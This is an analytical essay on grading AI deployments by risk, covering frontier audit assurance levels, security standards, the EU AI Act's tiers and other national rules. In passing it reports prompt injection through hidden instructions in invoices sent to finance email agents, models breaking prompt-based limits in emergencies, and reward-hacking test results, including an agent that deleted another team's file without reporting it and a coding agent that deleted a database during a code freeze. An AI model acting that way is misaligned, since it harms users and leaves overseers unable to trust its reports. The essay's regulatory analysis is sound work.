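*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions about a company's safety and security. They could in principle conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor, so a high AAL, like a high EAL, is not a mark of safety.

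| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internal workings, company records and staff | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
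| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult at best, and AAL-4 looked infeasible.

In this scheme, the potential adversary is the company under audit. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but might still miss sophisticated fraud. At AAL-4, they should be able to trust their conclusions even if a company with ample resources is trying hard to cheat. This helps grade evidence because it shows who could have deceived the auditors. A deployer could ask the same about its own approvals. If the team that built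 the email agent also chose the tests and reported the results, the evidence depends entirely on that team's honesty and skill.

An audit of a developer provides little information about a particular use of its model. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the overall risk. A change as small as enabling a new tool can make an earlier finding misleading. For example, if a company connects an audited model to its finance director's inbox, the auditors have not examined the resulting system.

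Such audits are also too expensive for most deployers. Few companies would spend $300,000 checking an email agent, but a developer can spread that expense over thousands of customers. It makes sense for outside auditors to examine the developer and for the deployer to test its own tools, permissions and data sources.

### The email agent under the three security schemes

Suppose a company gives its finance director an email agent that can read, send and forward mail.

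Under FIPS 199, confidentiality and integrity are both moderate, because a leak of confidential mail or a forged payment request could cause significant financial loss. Availability is low, because the director can read the mail without the agent for a few days. The highest of the three ratings is moderate, so the company would start from the moderate baseline. A ten-person firm might choose high if a single $88,000 fraud could ruin it. A hospital doctor's agent would also rate high if a forged message could lead a colleague to give a patient a fatal dose.

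Under IEC 62443, the target should be at least level 2, because criminals have already sent finance staff invoices with hidden instructions for email agents. Level 3 is more realistic for someone who can authorise large payments. No current model can credibly be rated level 3 by itself, because adaptive attackers have succeeded so often in tests. The company would therefore have to rely on the surrounding software, for example by placing the agent in a zone whose mail server blocks messages to unknown addresses.

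Under the Common Criteria, the result depends on what the vendor claims. A vendor could claim that the agent requires a password, encrypts stored mail and logs every message it sends, and could assume that incoming mail contains no hostile instructions. A laboratory might confirm these claims at EAL4, and the certificate would be correct but would not cover prompt injection. The finance director would learn more from a narrower evaluation of the mail server's blocking rule, even at EAL2.

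The three results can change independently. If the company lets the agent read mail only from colleagues, fewer attackers can reach it, but the mail already in the inbox is just as sensitive. If the company removes the agent's ability to send and forward mail, a successful attack does less damage, but strangers can still attempt one. If the company hires outside testers, it learns more about the agent, but the agent is no safer until someone fixes the problems they find.

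### What this adds to the medical approach

Under IEC 62304, manufacturers assume that software will fail, but that assumption doesn't settle how strong the controls around it must be. A deployer that also names the attacker, as IEC 62443 does, can test those controls against what that attacker could do. For example, if the finance director must approve each payment, the company should test that step with forged requests as convincing as those an organised fraudster would write.

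Security engineers also treat exposure, meaning how easily an attacker can reach a system, as separate from the harm a breach would do. This supports the two-factor scheme, but none of the security schemes here grades exposure on a scale. NIST leaves it to each agency's judgement, and IEC 62443 includes it only indirectly, through zones and the choice of attacker. The four grades of input openness could help provide such a scale, but they cover only what the model reads and leave out other attacks, such as stealing the director's password.

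The security schemes can't replace the medical ones, because they cover only breaches. If the symptom-advice chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until morning and the patient dies, nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any information. FIPS 199 would barely cover the death, whereas IEC 62304 would put the chatbot in its highest class.

The Common Criteria mainly adds a separate grade for evidence. For the finance director's agent, a company might record third-party input, consequence grade 3, organised fraudsters as the attacker to resist, and one afternoon of testing by the team that built it. A reader could see from this record that the testing is far too weak for the danger.

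## How do AI laws sort uses into tiers, and which uses do they misplace?

AI laws assign uses to risk tiers, which determine a company's legal duties regardless of how the company grades those uses itself. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sorts systems mainly by field, such as hiring or policing, and by intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Input openness has almost no effect on the tier. Legislators considered consequence when they chose the fields, but it usually doesn't affect how a provider classifies a particular system.

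### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page summarises the law's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, document the systems, test their accuracy and security, and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The levels can overlap, since a high-risk chatbot must also identify itself as AI.

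| Tier | Examples | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | Eight bans since February 2025, a ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| High risk, listed uses | CV sorting, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk, regulated products | AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, AI-generated images | 2 August 2026, with four extra months for marking the output of existing generators |
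| Minimal risk | Most other systems | No duties specific to the tier |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the two high-risk dates. It postponed the original ones, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards. Providers therefore still can't read most of the standards meant to show them how to comply.

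Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before a cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

The start date for the transparency duties didn't change. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on them in July, two weeks before the duties took effect.

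The Act's newest ban covers AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system made to produce such material. It also may not sell a system without reasonable safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. The provider therefore has to consider what strangers might type, which is probably the closest the Act comes to classifying systems by input openness.

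### Two routes to high risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the EU AI Act's two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI systems that are products already regulated by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. Such a system is high-risk if the product also requires assessment by an outside body before it can be sold.

The second route is a list called Annex III. It covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each field are high-risk.

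The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on these rules. It released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, no final version appears to exist. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

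Software that judges whether an individual deserves a loan is high-risk. But if the individual owns a company and personally backs the company's loan, the European Commission's draft would put the same kind of assessment outside the list, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner would probably disagree with this distinction, since they might lose their house over the decision.

### The exception for narrow tasks

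A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk tier if its provider can show that it does one of four limited kinds of work:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
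4. It prepares for an assessment.

Software that files visa documents in folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates could count as performing a narrow procedural task. If it labelled the same documents "useful" or "less useful", it wouldn't qualify, because those labels could influence the official's decision. This distinction is sensible because, as with the invoice sorter, the grade should depend on what happens after the software attaches a label. Similarly, software that finds the relevant laws for an official may count as preparatory, but software that recommends how to decide the case can't.

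The exception never applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or work performance. The CV-screening tool scores applicants, so it is high-risk whatever else its provider can show.

The exception begins with a general statement that systems without a significant risk of harm aren't high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, however, a system qualifies only by meeting one of the four conditions, and nobody separately assesses how dangerous it is. A harmless system that meets none of them therefore stays in the high-risk tier, while a system that meets one can leave it even though some risk remains.

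Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. These checks matter because providers, like deployers, save money by choosing the lower tier.

### Human reviewers and systems of several agents

Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk tier, because the tier depends on the system's intended purpose. A CV-screening tool is still a recruitment tool when a recruiter makes the final decision. Human involvement can at most help show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

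The Commission's approach resembles IMDRF's advice to choose a medical category before adding controls, whereas IEC allows an outside control to lower the class. The Commission's approach is safer for hiring, because recruiters who read only the top applications can't correct the rankings of the applications they didn't read.

The draft also prevents providers from avoiding the tier by splitting a system into parts. Suppose an employer uses one agent to extract each applicant's work history, another to compare it with the job description, and a third to write a shortlist. The first agent might qualify for the exception by itself, but the European Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system because together they influence who gets an interview. A part can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the decision about any individual.

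That is stricter than the security argument for separating models, which allows a lower grade for a model that can pass on only fixed labels. Both rules can be right because they address different harms. Restricting a model to fixed labels keeps it from passing on an attacker's instructions, but the labels can still be prejudiced. If the extracting agent labels everyone with a career break "incomplete", the other two agents will pass on the unfairness.

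The Act has no separate tier for agents. The European Commission explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. An agent's tools and permissions therefore affect its tier only if they change its purpose. If a company deploying a general email agent turns it into a tool for ranking job applications, for example, the company changes the agent's tier and takes on the duties of a provider.

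### Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada's federal government calculates a system's tier from a questionnaire. Departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions cover the system's design, algorithm and data, as well as the type of decision and its impact, and some answers count more than others.

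The score places a system in one of four impact levels. They range from level I, for decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, for decisions with very high impacts that are irreversible and perpetual. Each level covers about a quarter of the range of possible risk scores. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from the system's risk score, which would move a system with 55% of the possible risk points from level III to level II.

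These levels resemble consequence grades more than the EU's tiers do, because they take severity and reversibility into account. But the deduction is circular, because a department can use its safeguards to reach a lower level, which then requires fewer safeguards. Recording the level before and after the deduction would make this visible.

Canada's scheme also leaves out uses that don't involve administrative decisions. An agent that manages an official's email may never make or support such a decision, so the department wouldn't have to score it, however much damage a hidden instruction could do.

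The US federal government uses a single category, "high-impact", instead of four levels. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, although an agency can document why a particular use doesn't fit the definition. Agencies must test high-impact uses before deployment, assess their impact, keep monitoring them and ensure human oversight.

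This definition includes actions, so it could cover a coding agent that changes safety-critical software, even if the agent makes no decisions about people. But "principal basis" is vague, and an agency could argue that the AI was only one of several influences. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so a private company using the same coding agent has no duties under it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers private companies too. Under the Act, a system is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and is also used in a listed field, such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring or loan decisions. A business that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system qualifies.

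A harmless tool in a listed field is more likely to avoid the stricter duties under the Korean definition than under the EU's draft guidelines. But the Korean definition covers only tools that are both in a listed field and dangerous, so a dangerous tool outside those fields also avoids the duties. The companion chatbot would mostly face the rules for generative AI, such as telling users they are dealing with AI. None of the three countries considers who can write the model's input when assigning a use to a tier.

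### Tiers for models

Some legal tiers apply to a model rather than to any use of it. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the "systemic risk" category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers). Agent Liability EU's compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 3 Key Definitions* notes that developers of such models must report incidents and cooperate with the EU's AI Office. South Korea's computing threshold for safety duties is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

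A model tier can't replace a use tier, because the same model can run both an invoice sorter and a coding agent. But model tiers do suit dangers that come with the model itself, such as detailed knowledge of how to make weapons, and work that only the developer can do, such as training the model to resist prompt injection.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how safe it is to deploy. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, larger and more capable models weren't reliably more robust to attack. A deployer that chooses a small model to save money may therefore get one that is no harder to hijack, even though its developer has fewer legal duties.

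### The six example uses in the EU's tiers

The table compares the AI Act tier of each of the six uses with its grade. The tiers are estimates, since they depend partly on how the provider describes each product, and a court or authority could disagree.

| Use | Input | Consequence | Probable EU tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sorter | 4. Third-party | 1. Minor | Minimal |
| CV-screening tool | 4. Third-party | 2. Moderate | High risk |
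| Symptom-advice chatbot | 3. User-written | 3. Severe | High risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if it sorts emergency patients; otherwise transparency duties |
| Companion chatbot | 3. User-written | 3. Severe | Transparency duties |
| Email agent | 4. Third-party | 3. Severe | Minimal, or transparency duties if it deals directly with people |
| Coding agent | 4. Third-party | 4. Mass | Usually minimal |

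The only use that is certainly high-risk has the second-lowest consequence grade, while the use with the highest grade is usually in the lowest tier. This shows that sorting uses by field and purpose is different from sorting them by the worst credible harm. The mismatch doesn't prove that the law is wrong, because the grades are only a proposal.

The symptom-advice chatbot's tier, like its IMDRF category, depends heavily on how its provider describes it. If the provider advertises it for diagnosis, it will probably need an outside assessment under medical device law, which makes it high-risk. A provider that offers only "general health information" may avoid both the assessment and the high-risk tier. But a disclaimer alone may not be enough, because a product's whole presentation counts under the Commission's draft.

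The companion chatbot's tier can depend on how it detects the user's mood. The Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk where it isn't banned, but only if it uses biometric data. The European Commission counts the way someone types as biometric data, but not what they type. A companion that infers sadness from a user's typing rhythm could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from the sentence "I don't want to be here any more" would not be, even though the words are surely the better warning that the conversation has become dangerous.

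The coding agent is also difficult to place. Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines as limiting this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which a coding agent normally doesn't do. But the July regulation added that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That is a test of consequence, and it might cover a coding agent built to maintain a waterworks' software. It wouldn't cover an agent that maintains a hospital's appointment system, because hospitals aren't on the infrastructure list.

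The Act deals with attackers mostly after it has assigned a use to a tier. The European Union lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the dangers that the high-risk requirements address. The provider of a CV-screening tool must therefore protect it against hidden instructions once the rules apply. The provider of an email agent has no equivalent duty under the Act, even though criminals have already sent such instructions to finance staff.

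### Why legislators list fields

A list of uses lets a provider find its tier before it sells anything. A grade based on input openness and consequence depends on data sources, tools and permissions, which the provider of an email agent may not know and a customer can quickly change. Authorities would also struggle to check what every agent in use can access and do, while they can much more easily check whether a product is for hiring.

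Annex III leaves providers some uncertainty. The draft guidelines cover it in more than 140 pages, but providers still have to judge whether a task is "preparatory" or an influence is "material". A recruitment company can at least tell which part of the guidelines applies to it.

Lists also cover harms unrelated to strangers' input. Suppose an employer replaces CVs with a form that offers only fixed choices, including one for years out of work. The input is closed, so an attacker has nowhere to put an instruction. The tool can still mark down people who took time off to care for a relative, and it may do so consistently.

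Closing the input would make that discrimination easier to find, because a tester could compare every possible set of answers. But the employer has little reason to run the comparison unless the law requires it, and rejected applicants can't run it themselves. Deployers should therefore have to test for discrimination even when the input grade is low.

The high-risk tier also makes sense for the CV-screening tool because the Act places most of its duties on the provider, which may supply most employers in an occupation. At that scale, the tool's consequence grade is 3 instead of 2.

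### Does other law correct the low tiers?

Other laws besides the AI Act apply to these systems, so a low tier doesn't always mean weak protection. But those laws may not protect people enough. Anti-discrimination law already applied to hiring before the AI Act, and EU legislators still added a high-risk tier, partly because people often can't find out why an AI system treated them as it did.

Companion chatbots are the clearest case of too little protection. The EU AI Act mainly requires their providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which users generally know already. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but a chatbot can respond badly to a suicidal user without doing either. The EU's rules on platform risks cover a companion chatbot only if it belongs to a very large online platform.

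Product liability law fills part of the gap. For products sold from 9 December 2026, new EU rules cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. The prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to be careful. But a family has to bring a claim after the harm has happened, and it is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. Liability law does not require the provider to test the chatbot's replies to suicidal users before launch.

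This is therefore still an error, although the high-risk tier may not be the best correction. Human oversight is practical for a hiring decision but would be intrusive and very expensive for millions of private conversations. A more specific California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A rule like that addresses the danger with much less paperwork.

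The EU can't easily correct the tier either. The Commission reviews the Annex III list every year and can add uses, but only within the eight existing fields. When adding a use, it must consider factors such as the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and whether the harm is reversible. These resemble the factors behind the consequence grades. A companion chatbot would score badly on several of them, but it belongs to none of the eight fields, so Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to add it.

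The email agent's low tier is easier to defend because its worst harms are mostly breaches of security and privacy, which other laws address directly. The EU's data protection law requires companies to protect personal data with measures that suit the likelihood and severity of the risk. That duty applies to a company that connects an agent to an inbox full of customers' details, whatever the agent's tier under AI law. It also adjusts to the particular deployment, which a list of uses sorted by field can't do.

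From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices, among other security duties, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It isn't clear how this applies to prompt injection, a known weakness that David C says may never have a complete fix. A strict reading could keep most email agents off the market, while a loose one would add little protection. The law may also not cover agents offered purely as online services.

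The email agent probably doesn't need to be classified as high-risk under the AI Act, but it does need a clear security requirement, such as a limit on what it can send to new addresses without approval. A general duty to take "appropriate" measures leaves each company to decide for itself what that means, and many will discover the problem only after an attack.

How far other laws cover the coding agent depends on who runs it. EU cybersecurity law already requires hospitals, energy suppliers and other important organisations to manage risks to their systems, and banks have similar rules. A hospital that gives an agent unrestricted access to live systems may break those rules even though the AI Act puts the agent in its lowest tier. Those duties fall mainly on the organisations that run the systems. The agent's provider, which knows most about how it fails, may have no matching duty to test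 whether it deletes data or follows instructions in a stranger's support ticket. The AI Act therefore places the agent too low, but these other laws make the error smaller than the gap between "mass" consequences and "minimal" risk suggests.

### A harmless tool in the high-risk tier

Other laws can only add duties, so they can't correct a tier that is too high. Suppose a college uses a language model to recommend a beginner or intermediate evening Spanish class, based on a student's answers to 20 multiple-choice questions. The input is closed, and the consequence is minor because anyone in the wrong class can switch after the first lesson.

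The tool would probably still be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that assess what level of education a person should receive. Estimating a student's ability from their answers is likely to count as profiling, which rules out the exception. The provider couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by proving that the tool is harmless, because the draft guidelines don't allow that argument.

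The burden may be tolerable, since small companies can use simplified documentation and a college could replace the model with an ordinary answer key. But some providers will stop offering useful tools, and authorities will spend time on Spanish classes that they could have spent on dangerous uses.

The Commission can add conditions to the exception if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. But this power covers only the list of four conditions. The rule against profiling is in a separate part of the article, so relaxing it would take new legislation. A better rule would keep profiling in the high-risk tier by default, but exempt a system if its provider shows that the worst credible result is as minor as an hour in the wrong class.

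## Does a class hold when users can ask anything and the system keeps changing?

A grade or legal tier depends on a description of a system's purpose and components. Either part of that description can become false, because users may bring the system tasks that nobody planned for, and its owner may change the model, tools or connections without reviewing the grade.

### Why the law starts from intended purpose

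US law defines a medical device partly by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose or treat a disease. EU device law is similar, and the AI Act assigns most of its tiers by intended purpose.

Starting from a product's purpose makes sense because nobody can test for everything, and the purpose determines which tests matter. A scalpel must be sterile, for example, while a kitchen knife must withstand the dishwasher. This approach also keeps makers from being held responsible for every strange thing a customer does. It works best when the product's form limits its use, as with a blood pressure cuff, which can't examine a lung. A text box has no such limit, so users choose the task.

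In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) imagine a language model that helps family doctors decide which patients to refer for suspected lung cancer. The provider has specified the symptoms, the setting and an age range of 40 to 85. One doctor asks the model to check an X-ray for signs of cancer, as the provider planned. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model may answer both, although the provider tested it only for cancer.

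Onitiu and colleagues say that the second doctor's prompt introduces a new intended use. That is doubtful under the AI Act, because the provider defines the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse falls outside it by definition. But they are right in practice, because the provider's evidence doesn't cover the abscess answer.

The paper calls the usual method "forward-walking", in which a provider states the product's purpose, estimates the risks, reduces them and then monitors the product. It proposes that providers also work backward, by finding out what the model can do, who might use it and what could go wrong, and then refining the purpose. This would help a company that builds a medical product. The paper acknowledges that it wouldn't cover a provider that offers a general assistant and never states a medical purpose for it.

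### Can an instruction keep a model within its class?

A provider might try to restrict a model's tasks by telling it what it may not do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this on GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. Their prompt told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. The model could therefore support a professional's judgement but not direct it. A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break this rule, especially in an emergency.

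Each model then received three requests in each of five medical fields. The first asked about preventive care. The second described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 replies per model to each type of request. They repeated the experiment with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of final replies that gave the kind of advice only an authorised device should give.

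| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instruction worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, where the stakes were highest. GPT-4 broke the rule more often when asked directly than when the intern pleaded. The zeros for preventive care leave out a few lapses in which Llama-3, given the short prompt, displayed a forbidden recommendation and then replaced it with an apology.

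Breaking the rule may have been better for the patient. Some replies told the user to give naloxone for an opioid overdose, which is what a bystander with the drug should do. A model that followed its instructions would have withheld that advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which seems too generous. In their own examples, Llama-3 recommended aspirin for a stroke, though aspirin can make a bleeding stroke worse, and for an opioid overdose, which aspirin doesn't treat.

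The models date from May and October 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. The study also tested only two models, and it tested only prompts, not filters or special training. Relying on an instruction will probably still be a weakness when newer models produce different numbers. An incident in which Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze also suggests this.

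### Disclaimers and the "AI Doctor"

Many providers rely on a notice to the user, which is weaker than an instruction to the model. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examined a phone app called Health Tracker: BP Monitor, which had an estimated five million downloads by June 2024. The app recorded blood pressure and offered a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor", with cartoon characters who posed as specialists. When users first opened the app, they saw a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice.

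One tester told the AI Doctor about chest pain that got worse on the stairs. The chatbot suggested rest and an appointment with a cardiologist, when the patient needed immediate attention. Another tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. The chatbot suggested jet lag and missed the possibility of a blood clot in the lung. The paper reports only three test conversations, too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the worst credible harm from a symptom chatbot is realistic.

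Freyer and colleagues argue that the app is a medical device despite the notice, because its maker gave it a medical purpose. The main problem is enforcement. They list 16 health apps based on language models, none of which was approved as a device, although some only handled paperwork and may not have needed approval. As of January 2025, they had found no evidence of enforcement against such unapproved apps in the EU or the United States. Gilbert holds share options in Ada Health, which makes a competing symptom checker, but readers can check the chatbot's mistakes for themselves.

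They also recommend technical measures that keep a product's answers within its stated purpose, such as checking each output. These measures are much better than a notice because they affect what happens when a user ignores that purpose. They are easiest to apply to narrow products. A general assistant has no narrow purpose to enforce, and it can answer the same question about chest pain without its provider ever calling it a doctor.

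### Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

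An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

Consider three ways of selling the same general assistant, which can rank CVs if asked:

- The provider advertises it for "any task" and excludes nothing. The assistant is high-risk, because ranking job applicants is a foreseeable use.
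- The terms exclude recruitment, but an advertisement shows a manager using the assistant to choose whom to interview. It is still high-risk.
- The terms, manual and advertisements all exclude recruitment and every other high-risk use. The assistant probably escapes the tier, even if it still ranks CVs on request.

A literal reading of paragraph 12 would put nearly every general assistant in the high-risk tier by default, since providers usually sell them as useful for almost anything. An email agent could also fall in that tier if its provider advertised that it could handle everything in an inbox, because job applications arrive by email. But most providers would presumably rewrite their materials to leave the tier, since that is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements.

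The paragraph stops a provider from profiting from a high-risk use while denying responsibility for it in the small print, but it doesn't stop users from choosing that use. Whether a request to rank CVs counts as intended use or misuse still depends on the marketing materials, even though the consequence for a rejected applicant is the same.

Responsibility can then move to the employer, which takes on the provider's duties if it gives a general system a high-risk purpose. This is fair when a company deliberately builds a recruitment tool, but less practical when one manager pastes 40 CVs into an assistant. The employer may not know this has happened, and it can't document how someone else trained the model.

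Leaving every general assistant in the high-risk tier would also be a poor solution. Providers would have to manage the risks of hiring, lending, school admissions and asylum decisions, even for customers who only wanted a holiday plan. Putting all assistants in one tier would also do little to identify the dangerous ones. Paragraph 12 covers only uses that are already high-risk under the Act, so it wouldn't help with most companion chatbots or coding agents.

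A better rule would recognise an exclusion only if the provider could show that the product usually enforces it. An authority could send the assistant several hundred requests to rank applicants and see how many it carried out. A crude filter would refuse applicants who wanted help with their own CVs, so the authority should test legitimate requests as well. Some users would still get around the limit, but the provider would have to do more than state it in writing.

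### The FDA's position on decision support and chatbots

US law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 2016 exemption depends on what the software is intended to do. For example, it must not be intended to analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a professional's decision and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

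The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency now intends not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". The FDA doesn't define that phrase. The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace one issued 23 days earlier.

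In one of the FDA's new examples, which suits language models well, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must not analyse the image itself, and must base its recommendation on well-understood and accepted sources. The second condition is hard to verify for a model trained on enormous amounts of mixed text.

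The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* adds that the FDA looks at what a tool is for, not how it works. The FDA may therefore treat a program that can produce only 20 fixed recommendations the same as a language model that can write anything, even though the program can be tested more thoroughly.

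The exemption covers software for professionals. Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has previously indicated that decision support for patients and caregivers would count as a device and that device rules would apply in most cases. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated in practice. The piece's main example is ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, which can use health records that people upload. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

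The Petrie-Flom Center article argues that this statement alone doesn't determine the product's intended use. The FDA can also consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. According to the article, if OpenAI knows that people will ask for diagnoses and doesn't prevent it, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

This argument is persuasive for a product with "Health" in its name that reads medical records. But if the missing safeguard were enough by itself, the argument would also apply to search engines, which don't stop people from looking up their symptoms either. The FDA would need to draw a line between the two, perhaps at advice tailored to one person's records.

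The Commission's draft makes the provider of a broad product limit the product's purpose, whereas in the United States the FDA has to look beyond the provider's stated purpose and decide whether to act. For now, a symptom-advice tool may fall outside device rules when a doctor reviews its recommendations, and a similar chatbot for patients may avoid the rules because nobody enforces them. The second case is more worrying because no professional checks the advice.

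### When the model changes

A grade can become outdated even if users keep asking the same questions. The simplest cause is a new model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how differently models behave in the same situations. One of its tests measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get credit for completing it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

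*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. The rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so even models from the same family can differ by a factor of more than two. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost 80 times the rate for Astra. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

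These rates don't predict how often an email agent will cheat at work, because Gray Swan's scenarios test situations where cheating is possible. They do show that a deployer can't assume one model's test results apply to another. It also can't rely on a single safety score. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its safeguards against misuse for chemical weapons failed only about four times as often, and those for biological weapons about twice as often.

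Replacing the model usually leaves the input and consequence grades unchanged, because the same people can write to the system and it has the same tools. However, the deployer loses the evidence it gathered on the old model. The exception is a consequence grade based on what the old model managed to do. A weak model with permission to run any command on a server may have seemed harmless because its commands rarely worked, but a better model can use that permission effectively.

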